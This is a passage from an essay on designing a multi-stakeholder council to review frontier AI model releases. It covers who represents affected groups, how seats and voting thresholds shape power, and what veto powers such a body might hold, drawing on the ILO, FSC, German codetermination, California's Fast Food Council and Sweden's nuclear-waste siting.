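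Internal democracy is easy to misjudge because members can be heavily involved in an organisation without controlling its decisions. In *Civil Society's Democratic Potential*, Bolleyer (2024) analysed members' control over decisions separately from their involvement in activities, using data on 3,265 parties, interest groups and service organisations in Germany, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Organisations with more paid staff tended to give members less control, but their members were more involved. Around 47 per cent of the organisations that gave members no control still had very or extremely involved members.

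Professional staff can therefore displace members from decisions while keeping them busy. A survey cannot establish which change came first, but in one of Bolleyer's case studies, of the British campaign group Surfers Against Sewage, members had stopped using their voting rights before the organisation formally removed those rights. Managers now dominate its decisions. They still consult the regional volunteers on whom much of the work depends, so the group is far from having no real members, but the volunteers can no longer overrule the managers.

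The example council should therefore ask each organisation for the result of its last contested election, or for an example of members rejecting something the leadership wanted, and ignore attendance figures. It shouldn't reject an organisation for employing professionals, because somebody has to read a long technical file in a few weeks and most volunteers have other jobs. As a reasonable compromise, members could vote on the delegate's mandate and staff could do the work within it.

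The funding test should consider who could hurt the organisation by withdrawing money. A small grant from the developer may matter little to a large union but a great deal to a group with two employees. The power of recall lets members remove a delegate who starts to favour the company. Recall should need more than a handful of angry members, or the delegate could never agree to a compromise.

### Why some groups have nobody to send

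Many groups on the map will have no organisation that passes these tests. Mancur Olson gave the standard explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a campaign succeeds, everyone in the group benefits, including those who did nothing to help, so each member has a reason to let others contribute instead.

Suppose a hasty release would cost 10,000 small businesses $400 each, or $4 million in total, and a $200,000 campaign would prevent it. If every business contributed, each would pay only $20. But a business that keeps its $20 gets the same protection if the others succeed, and no business would spend $200,000 alone to save $400. Now suppose the developer would gain $4 million from the release. It can pay for a rival campaign by itself and still keep most of that gain. So only the developer campaigns, even though both sides have the same amount at stake.

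Olson thought large groups overcome this mainly through compulsion or through benefits reserved for members, such as insurance or legal advice. An association that grows by offering such benefits may have little interest in politics. Bolleyer and Correa, in *Advocacy in European Civil Societies*, accordingly treat advocacy as a collective benefit that competes with member-only benefits for an organisation's effort. In Bolleyer's larger study, only 36.4 per cent of organisations were regularly active in politics and also gave members control over the choice of leaders and basic rules.

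Olson's argument is too pessimistic if taken as a law, since environmental groups with large memberships exist. People join out of conviction, and foundations and wealthy donors often pay the starting costs. But conviction is less likely to motivate a small firm that uses ordinary accounting software, and a group that relies on donors will find it harder to pass the test of independent funding.

Public subsidy is the simplest remedy. Kaminski and Malgieri suggest that governments could fund stakeholder associations from their budgets, from fines on large technology companies or from a special tax. They warn that people the developer hires temporarily to take part may find it hard to contest its system. However, public funding lets the government choose which groups survive, and it may favour agreeable ones. Bolleyer found no significant direct relationship between dependence on state funding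 and member control, but the case studies suggest an indirect one, in which public money pays for more staff, who later support reforms that reduce members' power.

In the 1990s Philippe Schmitter, the theorist of corporatism, proposed that everyone pay a small compulsory contribution and receive vouchers to assign it to associations of their choice. To qualify for voucher money, an association would accept public duties such as electing its leaders and opening its accounts to inspection. This deals with Olson's free-rider problem because the contribution is compulsory, so nobody can save money by leaving the work to others.

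Vouchers favour well-known organisations. Most people have heard of a large children's charity, but very few could name the volunteers who maintain the software in their hospital's scanners. A well-known association could also spend part of its income on advertising for more vouchers. For the example council, vouchers would work better if they went only to people in a particular affected group. Each maintainer, for instance, could assign an equal share of a public fund to an organisation of their choice. This would require a reliable list of maintainers, which would take some work to compile, and people outside the country would get nothing unless the legislature included them.

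### Proxies for people who cannot choose

Some people on a stakeholder map cannot elect or recall a representative. Kaminski and Malgieri mention international bodies as possible stand-ins, such as UNICEF for children and the UN refugee agency for refugees, along with "witnesses" such as parents and carers. Lagerspetz accepts that a surrogate may improve the moral quality of a decision but denies that this is participation, because the people represented have not authorised anyone. Saunders, in *Defining the demos*, similarly argues that democracy concerns people's agency, so only agents can have a vote, and that not everyone with interests is an agent.

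A parent or paediatric specialist who speaks for children at least knows the children concerned, but adults have interests of their own. A school, for instance, might prefer to hide the theft of its pupils' records. The example council could meet much of the need for children's representation by asking hospitals and schools for specific evidence about children, which a children's organisation could dispute.

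Future people can never correct a proxy who misreads their interests, and nobody can vote on their behalf to keep the proxy's office open. Israel's parliament appointed a commissioner for future generations in 2001 and chose no successor when his term ended. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, Tännsjö argues more radically that present decisions cannot affect people several generations away, so leaving them out does not breach the all-affected principle. Many philosophers would dispute that conclusion, but the example council doesn't have to settle it, because its choice concerns a few weeks of exposure to attack. A proxy for future people fits better in decisions about how fast to develop AI overall.

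Foreigners are in a different position, because adults abroad can choose a representative. An American official would represent Kenyan hospitals less well than someone those hospitals had picked, and would answer to a government with its own reasons to favour an American company. The council should first ask existing international federations of hospitals or security-response teams to nominate someone, and apply the same tests to those federations. If no federation passes, an appointed proxy is better than nobody, provided the council publishes the proxy's advice and foreign organisations can contradict it.

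### Choosing between two rival organisations

Suppose two organisations apply to represent the volunteer maintainers. One is a foundation that supports 3,000 software projects and employs 60 people, including security specialists. Technology companies provide most of its income and choose most of its board, and the developer under review is among its largest sponsors. The other is a guild of 700 maintainers who pay small dues, elect a committee each year and can recall its delegate by petition. It has no staff, and nine in ten of its members work in just two programming languages.

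The guild passes more of the tests, but counting passes would be a poor way to choose. Its delegate might not know that a widely used program in a third language needs two months to repair, and the hospitals relying on that program would suffer for the mistake. The foundation's delegate would probably know, but might hesitate to say so if the developer wanted to launch in three weeks.

The council should base its choice on which organisation's failing it can correct in time. With money and a few weeks' work, the guild could consult maintainers outside its membership, and the council could require the foundation to supply technical evidence. Making the foundation independent would be much harder, because the council would have to replace its board and much of its income. The guild should therefore get the seat, but only for a year and on condition that it carries out the consultation. During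 that year, the council could compile a roll of maintainers from the public records of widely used projects and hold an election open to all of them, with candidates from either organisation.

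## Dividing seats and votes

Once the legislature has chosen the groups, it has to decide how many votes each one gets and how many votes a decision takes. It should settle both together, because a group's votes give it power only if other groups sometimes need them to win. From 1958 to 1972 Luxembourg had one of the 17 votes in the Council of the European Economic Community, where 12 votes could pass a proposal from the European Commission. The other five countries each had two or four votes, so their votes in favour always added up to an even number. Luxembourg's vote could have changed the result only if they had added up to 11, which was impossible.

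### Calculating voting power

Suppose the example council has nine votes. Frontier developers, including the one under review, have four. Government agencies have three, and affected groups have two, one for hospitals and one for the volunteer maintainers. Suppose also, for now, that the members of each bloc all vote the same way.

In 1954, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik published a way to measure power in such a body. In their method, blocs join a proposal's supporters one at a time, in every possible order. Three blocs, for example, can join in six orders. In each order, the pivot is the bloc whose votes turn a losing coalition into a winning one. A bloc's Shapley-Shubik index is the share of orders in which it is the pivot.

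| Order of joining | Running total | Pivot at 5 votes | Pivot at 6 votes | Pivot at 7 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, government, affected groups | 4, 7, 9 | Government | Government | Government |
| Developers, affected groups, government | 4, 6, 9 | Affected groups | Affected groups | Government |
| Government, developers, affected groups | 3, 7, 9 | Developers | Developers | Developers |
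| Government, affected groups, developers | 3, 5, 9 | Affected groups | Developers | Developers |
| Affected groups, developers, government | 2, 6, 9 | Developers | Developers | Government |
| Affected groups, government, developers | 2, 5, 9 | Government | Developers | Developers |

If a decision takes five votes, each bloc is the pivot twice and has one third of the power. Any two blocs can win, so the developers gain nothing from having twice as many votes as the affected groups. At six votes, nobody can win without the developers, who have two thirds of the power while the other blocs have one sixth each. At seven, the developers and the government need only each other, so they have half the power each and the affected groups have none, despite casting 22 per cent of the votes.

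Raising the threshold therefore does not always give the smallest bloc more protection. At eight votes all three blocs must agree, and each bloc's index returns to one third, the same as at five. But at five votes two blocs can overrule the third, while at eight any one bloc can block every decision.

Rules on conflicts of interest can also shift power in an unexpected direction. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), a private body that certifies wood and paper from responsibly managed forests, expects directors to abstain when they have a conflict, according to its *Statutes*. On the example council, a similar rule would remove the vote of the developer under review and leave the other developers with three. If decisions still took six votes, the developers and the government would be the only pair of blocs able to reach that number, and the affected groups' power would fall from one sixth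 to zero. Setting the threshold at two thirds of the votes cast would not help, since two thirds of eight rounds up to six. With a threshold of five votes, each of the three blocs would still have a third of the power.

### What the index leaves out

The calculation treats every ordering as equally likely. If the government nearly always sides with the developers, the affected groups' one third is worth very little, even under the five-vote rule.

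Blocs can also split. Suppose the developers still vote together, but the three officials and the two delegates from affected groups each decide alone. If a decision needs five votes, the developers need only one of those five people. They are the pivot unless they join first or last, so their index rises from one third to two thirds. Each of the others has an index of one fifteenth. This gives the hospitals and the maintainers good reason to agree on a position before the meeting, and the developers good reason to offer one of them a separate deal.

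Persuasion, which the index cannot measure, can matter more than either. A maintainer with only one vote may win all three government votes by showing that a repair will take eight weeks.

Whoever controls the agenda can change the result of a vote without changing anyone's preferences. Suppose the government most wants a three-week delay but prefers immediate release to a six-month delay. The affected groups want the longest delay possible, and the developers want none. If the chair offers only immediate release or a six-month delay, immediate release wins seven votes to two. If the chair instead offers immediate release or a three-week delay, the delay wins five to four.

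These gaps affect proposals for AI bodies that promise equal power. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving representatives of surveilled communities as much decision-making power as technical experts and ethicists. Equal numbers of seats would not achieve that if the experts voted together and the community representatives did not.

### Two government votes, one employer, one worker

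The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, gives governments half the votes. Under the *Constitution of the International Labour Organisation* (1919), each member country sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate to a yearly conference. A Convention, the ILO's term for a binding treaty, needs two thirds of the votes cast. If each group voted as a bloc, governments would have two thirds of the power, as the developers do on the example council at six votes, and the other two groups would have one sixth each.

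But delegates vote individually, and governments often disagree. Employers have a quarter of the votes, less than the third they would need to block a Convention. Even if they all voted together on a full turnout, they would have to win over about one government delegate in six. The same is true of workers. This protects each side from a veto by the other, but it lets governments decide most close votes. If governments are divided too, deadlock is likely.

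Governments also appoint the other delegates, in agreement with the country's most representative employers' and workers' organisations. If a government names only an employer or only a worker, that delegate may speak but not vote. The rule stops a government from gaining a vote by naming a friendly employer and no worker. It also lets a government deny a vote to an employer it dislikes by failing to name a worker.

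In June 2026 this system produced a treaty that covers management by algorithm. The conference adopted Convention No. 193, on work arranged through digital platforms, by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). The treaty covers taxi drivers, couriers, and people who label data or moderate content online. According to Bot Populi's *Can the new ILO convention on decent work in the platform economy* (2026), which gives the union side's account, platforms must tell workers and their representatives when automated systems monitor or evaluate work or make decisions about it, and how far this affects working conditions. Workers who lose pay or their account can get a written explanation and a human review.

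The final vote was far more lopsided than the negotiations. In June 2025, a proposal to draft a binding Convention had passed by 1,480 votes to 1,064, according to CICOPA's *Is this a giant leap in the making*. That was 58 per cent in favour, well short of two thirds. The totals exceed the number of delegates because ILO committees weight votes so that the three groups count equally.

Bot Populi describes an employers' spokesperson who routinely opposed new duties or tried to tie them to existing national practice, yet most employers voted for the ILO's gig-work standard. Concessions help to explain the change. The union side had wanted access to the algorithms' source code but got information about their use and effects instead. The duty to pay a minimum wage covers only employees. In Nation Thailand's *ILO adopts first global labour standard for gig workers, riders*, the head of the International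 Organisation of Employers praised the text for letting each country determine employment status under its own laws.

According to the union account in Bot Populi, the delays also left the conference without time to adopt companion guidance on how to carry out the duties. National Law Review's *ILO Adopts First Global Labor Standard for Platform Work* (2026), however, reports that a non-binding Recommendation accompanies the treaty. But the ILO's own closing statement, *International Labour Conference ends with adoption of the first Convention* (2026), describes only the Convention, which makes the union account more likely.

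Voting yes also carried fairly little risk, because a Convention binds only the countries that ratify it. This one takes effect a year after the second ratification. The American government voted against it and can stay outside it. A developer could not opt out of the example council's decisions this way, so its delegates would probably fight harder over every clause.

### A majority in every chamber

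The FSC makes it much easier for one group to block a decision. Its members join an economic, a social or an environmental chamber, and each chamber has a third of the votes however many members it has. Within each chamber, members from richer countries (the North) hold half the votes and members from poorer ones (the South) hold the other half. If a chamber had 200 northern organisations and 50 southern ones, each southern vote would count four times as much as a northern one. According to FSC's information for prospective members, individuals share only 10 per cent of the vote in each half, so a timber company could not take over a chamber by signing up its staff.

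The assembly rules in FSC (2025) require a motion to win a majority in every chamber and two thirds of all votes. Half of one chamber can therefore block a motion that everyone else supports. At full turnout, that half holds one sixth of the total voting power. By contrast, employers at the ILO hold a quarter of the votes but cannot block a Convention on their own.

The economic chamber used this power at the FSC's 2022 assembly in Bali, according to *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting in Bali*, by Earthsight, a campaign group strongly critical of the FSC. A motion on mandatory tracing of certified wood won 74 per cent of the total vote but failed because the economic chamber opposed it by 54 to 46. Another motion would have required companies that advertise an FSC trading certificate to handle some certified wood. It won 69 per cent overall but failed because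 74 per cent of the economic chamber voted against it. Earthsight counts a motion on the culture at the FSC's headquarters as a third industry veto, but that motion won only 52 per cent overall and would have failed the two-thirds rule anyway.

The chamber rule protected the industry's critics at the same meeting. A board member proposed a new way to expel members who denigrated the FSC, and 73 per cent of the economic chamber voted in favour, but the social and environmental members rejected it. Such a rule favours whichever side prefers the status quo, which will often be the industry when the body oversees one.

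Such a deadlock need not be permanent. In October 2025 the members passed a motion for a roadmap towards a digital system to control the volumes of wood sold as certified (FSC, 2025). The 2022 motion, judging by its title in FSC's *Motions Outcome*, had asked for the tracking system itself. The economic chamber's veto delayed the reform by three years, and the version the members then passed looks weaker.

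Equal chambers also make it hard to admit a new group. Indigenous organisations join one of FSC's three existing chambers, depending on their main purpose. FSC's *Motions Outcomes* (2025) lists a proposal to give them a fourth chamber, and FSC's *Amendments to Section 5.2 of the Rules of Procedure* (2025) would have exempted that proposal from a ban on late motions. A fourth equal chamber would cut each existing chamber's share of the vote from a third to a quarter and add another veto, and every existing chamber would have to approve the change. FSC did not list the proposal among the motions that passed.

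On the example council, requiring a majority in every bloc would give both the affected groups and the developers a veto. Which veto mattered more would depend on what happened when the council reached no decision. If the release went ahead anyway, the developers could block every safeguard by voting no. If the release had to wait, the affected groups could withhold their votes to win more concessions while defenders went without the tool.

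A better rule would require five of the nine votes, including at least one from the affected groups. The developers and the government could not decide alone, and neither the hospitals nor the maintainers could block a decision without the other. But if the hospitals' and maintainers' delegates voted together, they would be the pivot in four of the six orderings, giving them two thirds of the power. That much power is hard to justify for every decision about a product. The council could reserve the rule for decisions that leave less time for repairs than the statute normally requires, and settle the rest by any five votes.

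### Quorum, ties, chairs and terms

A quorum is the minimum participation that makes a vote valid. The FSC requires members with more than half the voting power in each chamber to take part, which stops one interest from passing rules while the others are away. It also lets a chamber that expects to lose prevent a valid vote by not taking part. If barely half of a chamber votes, about a quarter of its total voting power is enough to block a motion.

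Depending on the rules, abstentions can invalidate a vote. At the FSC they count towards the quorum but not the result, so members can stay neutral without putting the quorum at risk. At the ILO they do not count towards the quorum, which requires the votes for and against to equal at least half the number of delegates attending. In 2005 a proposed Convention on work in fishing received 288 votes in favour and 8 against, but it failed because 139 delegates had abstained, leaving the vote one short of the quorum. The conference adopted a revised version two years later.

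The 2014 FSC statutes deal with boycotts by sending the question to a postal or electronic ballot within two months, with no quorum. The example council could hold a second vote like this within three days. Without one, a developer's allies could stay away from meetings until it was too late to decide.

A casting vote is an extra vote that the chair uses to break a tie. The example council has an odd number of votes, but it could still tie if a member abstained and the rules required only a majority of votes cast. A casting vote prevents that deadlock, but it gives the chair's bloc an extra vote when one vote decides the outcome. The FSC's board has 12 directors, four from each chamber, and its chair has no casting vote. If the directors cannot reach consensus, a decision takes seven votes, including at least two from each chamber, so a tied proposal fails. The Speaker of the British House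 of Commons has a casting vote but by convention uses it to allow further debate or to leave things as they are. For the example council, a casting vote limited to procedure would prevent deadlock over how meetings run without letting the chair decide a release.

The chair's ordinary powers matter more than the casting vote. At an FSC assembly, the board's chair presides, rules on points of order and may continue a debate that members want to end. The order of business also matters, because any motion the assembly does not reach lapses. Under FSC rules, the order of policy motions is set by a survey that counts every member equally, without the usual weighting by chamber. A chamber with many members could therefore push its own motions up the list and leave a smaller chamber's motions to lapse.

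The ILO's governing body must elect a chair and two vice-chairs, one from each of its three groups. This keeps any group from controlling the leadership, though officers who disagree may struggle to settle an agenda. A chair from outside all three blocs would be safer for a body that may have only a few weeks to review a model. The blocs might never agree on a name, so the statute should specify who appoints the chair if they haven't done so within, say, a month. Any two delegates should also be able to put an option to a vote, so that the chair can't limit the choice to immediate release or a six-month delay.

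Terms of office involve a similar choice between stability and control. ILO governing body members serve three years and face election together, so a group can replace all its representatives at once. FSC directors serve four years and may serve two terms in a row, and half are elected every two years. Staggered terms preserve experience and protect the board from a single bad election, but a chamber that has lost confidence in all its directors needs two elections to replace them. Removing a director early requires a vote of the board and then of the whole membership, so the other chambers can keep a director whose own chamber wants that person out.

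In the example council, only the group that chose a delegate should be able to recall them. Two-year terms, with half the seats up for election each year, would give most delegates time to learn the work and see several models through review. The maintainers' first delegate would be an exception, serving only one year. Delegates should stay on until their successors arrive, as FSC directors do, or a late election could leave the affected groups with one vote when the next model comes up for review.

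## Choosing the body's powers, from comment to veto

If the developer can ignore the example council, how the statute divides the nine votes makes little difference. The legislature also has to decide what the council, and each group that deals with it, can make the developer do.

### Seven powers, from weakest to strongest

| Power | What a hospital association could do with it | How the developer could get round it |
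|---|---|---|
| Being informed | Learn the release date before the public does | Tell the hospitals too late for them to act |
| Commenting | Warn that repairs will take five weeks | Ignore the warning |
| Receiving a reasoned reply | Make the developer explain in writing why three weeks are enough | Give vague reasons |
| Setting the agenda | Put a five-week delay to a vote | Win the vote |
| Delaying | Hold up the release while hospitals finish a repair | Wait |
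| Deciding jointly | Withhold agreement until the terms change | Find the votes elsewhere |
| Vetoing | Stop the release alone | Offer the hospitals something in return |

The order is only approximate. A two-month delay can work like a veto if a rival releases a similar model after one month. A right to a reasoned reply can be worth more than a vote that always loses, because journalists and judges can check written reasons. The holder of a veto can block a plan but can't make the developer produce a better one, except by threatening to use the veto.

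Sherry Arnstein, a former adviser to the US housing department on citizen participation, published the best-known ranking of this kind in 1969. Her ladder has eight rungs. On the bottom two (manipulation and therapy), officials try to educate or "cure" the people taking part. Arnstein classed the next three (informing, consultation and placation) as tokenism. The top three (partnership, delegated power and full citizen control) give citizens real power. On this scale, the first two powers in the table are tokenism and joint decision is partnership. Arnstein treated a citizens' veto as a form of delegated power. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) apply the ladder to AI in *Position* and say that developers usually leave users at informing or consultation, if they involve them at all.

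Arnstein was writing about residents facing a city hall, so she could treat higher rungs as better. That is harder when the affected groups disagree. Giving the hospitals a veto would also give them power over the security firms and small businesses that want the model sooner.

A newer scale measures how much of a decision a company or government hands over. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, define six Democracy Levels:

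| Level | Who decides |
|---|---|
| L0 | The company or government decides alone |
| L1 | A democratic process gives advice, which the company interprets as it likes |
| L2 | The process produces a complete decision, which takes effect unless the company amends or vetoes it under rules fixed in advance |
| L3 | The company cannot veto the decision |
| L4 | Binding processes also start automatically, for example whenever the company plans to deploy a new model |
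| L5 | The democratic system also decides when and how to use such processes |

The step between levels can be small, as in Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project. A roughly representative group of Americans proposed and rated principles for an AI model to follow. Anthropic edited the results, trained a research model on them, and later used one of the clauses in training a model it released. Ovadya and colleagues place the project at L1. They say it could have reached L2 if Anthropic had set its criteria beforehand for accepting or rejecting the public's principles.

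One company can be at different levels for different decisions. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding rulings on individual posts (L4) but only advises on Meta's general policies (L1). Anyone judging such a body should therefore ask which decisions its strongest power covers. Binding rulings on individual customers would be a poor substitute for influence over a model's release.

Ovadya and colleagues suggest that a developer might put its release decisions at L2, which would give the developer a veto over the public body, whereas a council that can stop a developer holds the veto itself. The levels have no obvious place for a body that can only block or delay. They are also meant for processes whose participants are in some sense equals, usually a representative group chosen by lot. A council of organised groups may not qualify, however much power it has. The Oversight Board, for example,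 was never meant to be representative. Ovadya and colleagues warn that moving a poorly informed or unrepresentative process up the levels can bind everyone to a bad decision.

### Worker seats on German boards

German law gives employees seats on companies' supervisory boards, an arrangement called codetermination. The supervisory board appoints, pays and can dismiss the company's executives, and it often has to approve large investments. In firms with 500 to 2,000 employees, the staff elect a third of the board. In larger firms they elect half, but the chair, who generally represents the shareholders, can break ties.

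In *Labor in the Boardroom*, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2019) used a change in the law to test whether these seats raise wages. Before August 1994, nearly every stock corporation, however small, had to give employees a third of the supervisory board. A reform ended that duty for corporations formed after 10 August 1994, unless they grew past 500 employees, while older corporations had to keep their worker directors. The economists compared firms founded in the two years before the cutoff with those founded in the two years after. As a check, they made the same comparison among limited liability companies, whose rules did not change.

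The firms with worker directors paid wages 0.4 to 2.3 per cent higher, a difference too small to distinguish from zero, and the main estimates rule out an increase above about 4 per cent. By comparison, union members in the United States typically earn 10 to 20 per cent more than similar workers. The seats did not reduce investment either. The firms with worker directors had, if anything, more capital, although some economists had predicted that owners would invest less if workers could claim more of the proceeds.

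Jäger and Schoefer (2026) review this and later research in *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* and give three reasons for such small effects. Worker directors are nearly always a minority, so shareholders can outvote them. Many European firms already consult their staff informally. And unions and labour law deal with many of the same problems.

The first reason applies to the example council, where the affected groups have two votes out of nine. But small effects on wages do not prove that minority seats are useless, because supervisory boards don't set wages. Many of their votes are also unanimous, which could mean that the worker directors win concessions before the vote or that they give in because they would lose, and wage records cannot show which.

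Evidence on equal seats is older and weaker. In 1951 West Germany gave workers half the supervisory board in large coal, steel and mining companies. Jäger and colleagues report that the economist Jan Svejnar found in 1981 that the change raised wages by about 6 per cent. He used industry averages, so other changes in those industries might explain part of the rise.

Finland's experience suggests that weaker rights can have some effect. A 1991 law gave workers a right to representation in firms with at least 150 employees and let each firm negotiate the form, which usually meant sharing information. Jäger and Schoefer report small wage gains and larger gains in labour productivity. Both sides benefit when a factory runs better, so sharing information can be enough to change what managers do. It is less likely to be enough when a delay would give the hospitals an extra month but lose the developer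 a month of sales.

### California's council without a chair

California's Fast Food Council has more formal power than the worker minority on a German company's board. Its nine voting members are two representatives of the fast food industry, two restaurant owners or franchisees, two employees, two advocates for employees, and a neutral member of the public as chair. According to a term sheet from the National Restaurant Association, the industry's lobby, the governor appoints seven of them, including the chair. The leaders of the two legislative chambers choose the advocates.

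The council's powers shrank before it first met. According to the labour law blog OnLabor, the 2022 version could issue binding standards and set a minimum wage of up to $22 an hour, though the Legislature could stop a standard from taking effect. Industry groups started a referendum petition the day after the governor signed the 2022 bill. The petition suspended the law, according to the summary of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1228* (2023). That bill enacted a compromise between the industry and the Service Employees International Union.

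The 2023 bill itself set a wage of $20 from April 2024 and left the council to consider capped yearly increases from 2025. Lewitt Hackman's *Hot Out of the Oven* notes that the council cannot create paid sick leave or holidays. According to another law firm, Epstein Becker Green, the council also lost the sole authority to issue standards. It now sends proposals to the state's Labor Commissioner, who issues the rules. Littler, a firm that represents employers, explains that if the commissioner thinks a proposal exceeds the council's authority or breaks the state's rule-making procedure, the council gets written reasons within 60 days and can revise the text. On the scale of seven powers, the council started close to joint decision and ended nearer to setting the agenda with a right to a reasoned reply.

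By May 2026, the council had not held a full meeting since 2024, though it still had four staff. Its chair had resigned in early 2025 after the governor appointed him to another state post, and the governor had not replaced him. The law requires two meetings a year but does not say who should enforce this, according to CalMatters' *California’s ‘groundbreaking’ fast food council lacks a leader* (2026). By leaving the seat empty, the governor had in effect vetoed everything the council might do, without having to give a reason.

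Economists have studied the $20 wage closely. Because the Legislature chose that wage, their results cannot show whether a council makes good decisions, but they do show what a council's members would have to argue about.

| Study | Wages | Jobs | Prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Reich, University of California, Berkeley | Up 11 per cent | No fall | Up about 1.5 per cent |
| Arindrajit Dube | Up about 7 per cent | Estimates on either side of zero | Not studied |
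| Jeffrey Clemens and co-authors | Not reported | Down about 3.5 per cent after two years | Up 3.3 to 3.6 per cent |

Reich's figures come from a working paper that Fortune (2026) reported in April. The disagreement over jobs depends partly on the choice of comparison. *Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage* (Dube, 2026) finds that the estimated loss nearly disappears when the comparison gives more weight to places whose earlier trends were similar to California's. Across 32 versions of the calculation, the results range from about 2 per cent fewer jobs to about 2 per cent more. *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage* (Clemens, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) finds a larger loss than any of these, with similar results in two separate sets of official data.

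The price estimates differ partly because they measure different things. *The Effects of California's $20 Fast Food Minimum Wage on Prices* (Clemens, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) covers all food eaten away from home, including at full-service restaurants. An employer member of the council told CalMatters that he wanted it to order its own study of prices and jobs, while a worker member rejected the claim that the wage had hurt business. A working council could at least have made the two sides agree on what to measure before seeing the results.

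### A local veto in Sweden

Sweden gave local councils much stronger power over where to bury spent nuclear fuel. Under its Environmental Code, the national government needed the consent of the municipality that would host the repository. It could override a refusal only if the project was exceptionally important to the nation and no other suitable site was available.

SKB, a company that the nuclear utilities own, began looking for a repository site in the early 1990s. Voters in the northern municipality of Storuman rejected further work in a 1995 referendum, voters in Malå did the same in 1997, and SKB left both places. It then investigated Oskarshamn and Östhammar, which already had nuclear power stations, and chose Östhammar in 2009. Östhammar's municipal council approved the repository by 38 votes to 7 in October 2020, and the government approved it in January 2022.

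Besides stopping projects, the veto forced SKB to look for a willing host and spend years answering its questions. A fund financed by the nuclear industry paid for the municipalities' own work on the plans. SKB also promised the two finalists development worth up to 2 billion kronor, with the larger share going to the one that did not get the repository. It is hard to say how freely Östhammar consented, because its residents knew the industry well but many also depended on it for work.

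The same kind of veto could work for data centres, because a company refused by one town can ask another. It works badly for a model release. Malå decided only for itself when it refused, but a hospital that refused an early release would be deciding for every hospital, bank and software maintainer in the country, since attackers with access to the model can reach all of them.

### The proposal for institutional vetoes

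Sahoo and colleagues want committees at universities and similar institutions to have a legally protected power to veto the transfer or deployment of AI research that could serve military or surveillance purposes. The committees could use this veto when the research meets conditions set in advance, such as use in weapons that lack meaningful human control. Inquiry and publication would stay free, although one of the model rules they propose for research grants requires a committee's review before publication.

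Their sample charter sets up a committee of eight: three faculty researchers, two ethicists or policy experts, two community representatives and a lawyer. A veto requires five votes within 30 days of someone raising a case. The researcher can appeal to a separate board, and the committee reconsiders every veto once a year.

This charter gives affected communities less power than Sahoo and colleagues call for in the rest of the proposal, where affected people hold veto authority directly and their objections can block a project. Under the charter, the veto belongs to the committee as a whole. The two community members have a quarter of the votes and would need three others to agree with them to veto a project, while the researchers and ethicists could impose a veto without them.

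Their precedents are also mixed. They describe the ethics boards that review medical research as having real veto power, and such boards can stop a study before it begins. But they acknowledge that the boards consider only risks to the people taking part. A board with the same remit would protect the people who test a hacking model, but not the hospitals it might later be used against. They also count the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections as a form of veto, but the agency cannot impose sanctions and has to refer violations to the UN Security Council.

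A small mathematical model accompanies the proposal. In the model's standard case, responsibility passes along a chain of six actors and only about 13 per cent of it remains enforceable. The model assumes that any veto raises this to 100 per cent, so it is not evidence that a real veto would do so.

No leading AI company seems to have handed over anything comparable. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues wrote in October in *Who Can Say No?* (2026) that no frontier laboratory, as far as they could see, had described who outside the company could stop anything. They propose a supervisor who could halt any action on a short, published list, such as releasing a model above a stated capability level. A concern would go first to a named senior person, next to the board and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step.

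They also want proof that the power works, either from past use or from a test that outsiders have watched. Their example is the Swiss bank Credit Suisse. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers and used many of them, but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

### How many objections should stop a release

Suppose five affected groups (hospitals, software maintainers, small businesses, workers, and users abroad) could each file an objection to a release, even those without a vote on the example council. Suppose also that each group, judging independently, wrongly objects to a safe model 5 per cent of the time and recognises a dangerous one 60 per cent of the time.

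If any one group can veto a model, a safe model passes only when all five groups accept it. The chance of that is 0.95⁵, or 77.4 per cent, so the groups block a safe model 22.6 per cent of the time. A dangerous model passes only if all five miss the danger, and the chance of that is 0.4⁵, or 1.0 per cent.

If blocking a model takes three objections, a dangerous model passes when none, one or two of the groups recognise the danger. The chances of these three outcomes are 1.0, 7.7 and 23.0 per cent, which add up to 31.7 per cent.

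| Objections needed to block | Chance of blocking a safe model | Chance of passing a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| One | 22.6% | 1.0% |
| Two | 2.3% | 8.7% |
| Three | 0.1% | 31.7% |

The best rule depends on how common dangerous models are and how much worse it is to release a dangerous model than to block a safe one. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 proposed releases are dangerous. Lowering the number of objections needed to block a release from three to two would block about 20 more safe models and stop about 12 more dangerous ones. That is worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model is at least twice as bad as blocking a safe one. Lowering the number from two to one would block another 193 safe models and stop only about four more dangerous ones, which makes sense only if a dangerous release is at least 50 times as bad. It might be that bad if the model could help someone shut down a power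 grid, but it clearly isn't if the main danger is a few weeks of extra work for security staff.

Real groups would not judge independently, because they would probably all read the same test results from the developer. If the tests missed a danger, so would every group. In the extreme case, all five groups always reach the same verdict, so the number of objections needed to block a model makes no difference. They block a safe model 5 per cent of the time and pass a dangerous one 40 per cent of the time, as one group would.

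More realistically, the groups might share a single judgement on half of the models and judge the rest independently. A one-objection veto would then pass 20.5 per cent of dangerous models, up from 1.0 per cent when all judgements are independent, and would still block 13.8 per cent of safe ones. A two-objection rule would pass 24.4 per cent of dangerous models and block only 3.6 per cent of safe ones. The one-objection veto would therefore stop only slightly more dangerous models than the two-objection rule, but block nearly four times as many safe ones. Paying for a second, separate test of the model might do more good than giving another group the right to object.

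Changing the rule would also change the error rates. A group that can block a release on its own has a reason to object to a model it believes is safe, because the developer may pay it to withdraw the objection. If that raised wrongful objections from 5 to 15 per cent per group, a single-objection veto would block 55.6 per cent of safe models. Groups might also check less carefully if they expected another group to catch the danger.

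These figures are a reason to let two groups together impose a short delay and to require a council vote for longer ones. A mistaken two-week delay does limited damage, so the number of objections needed can be low.

### A 30-day review

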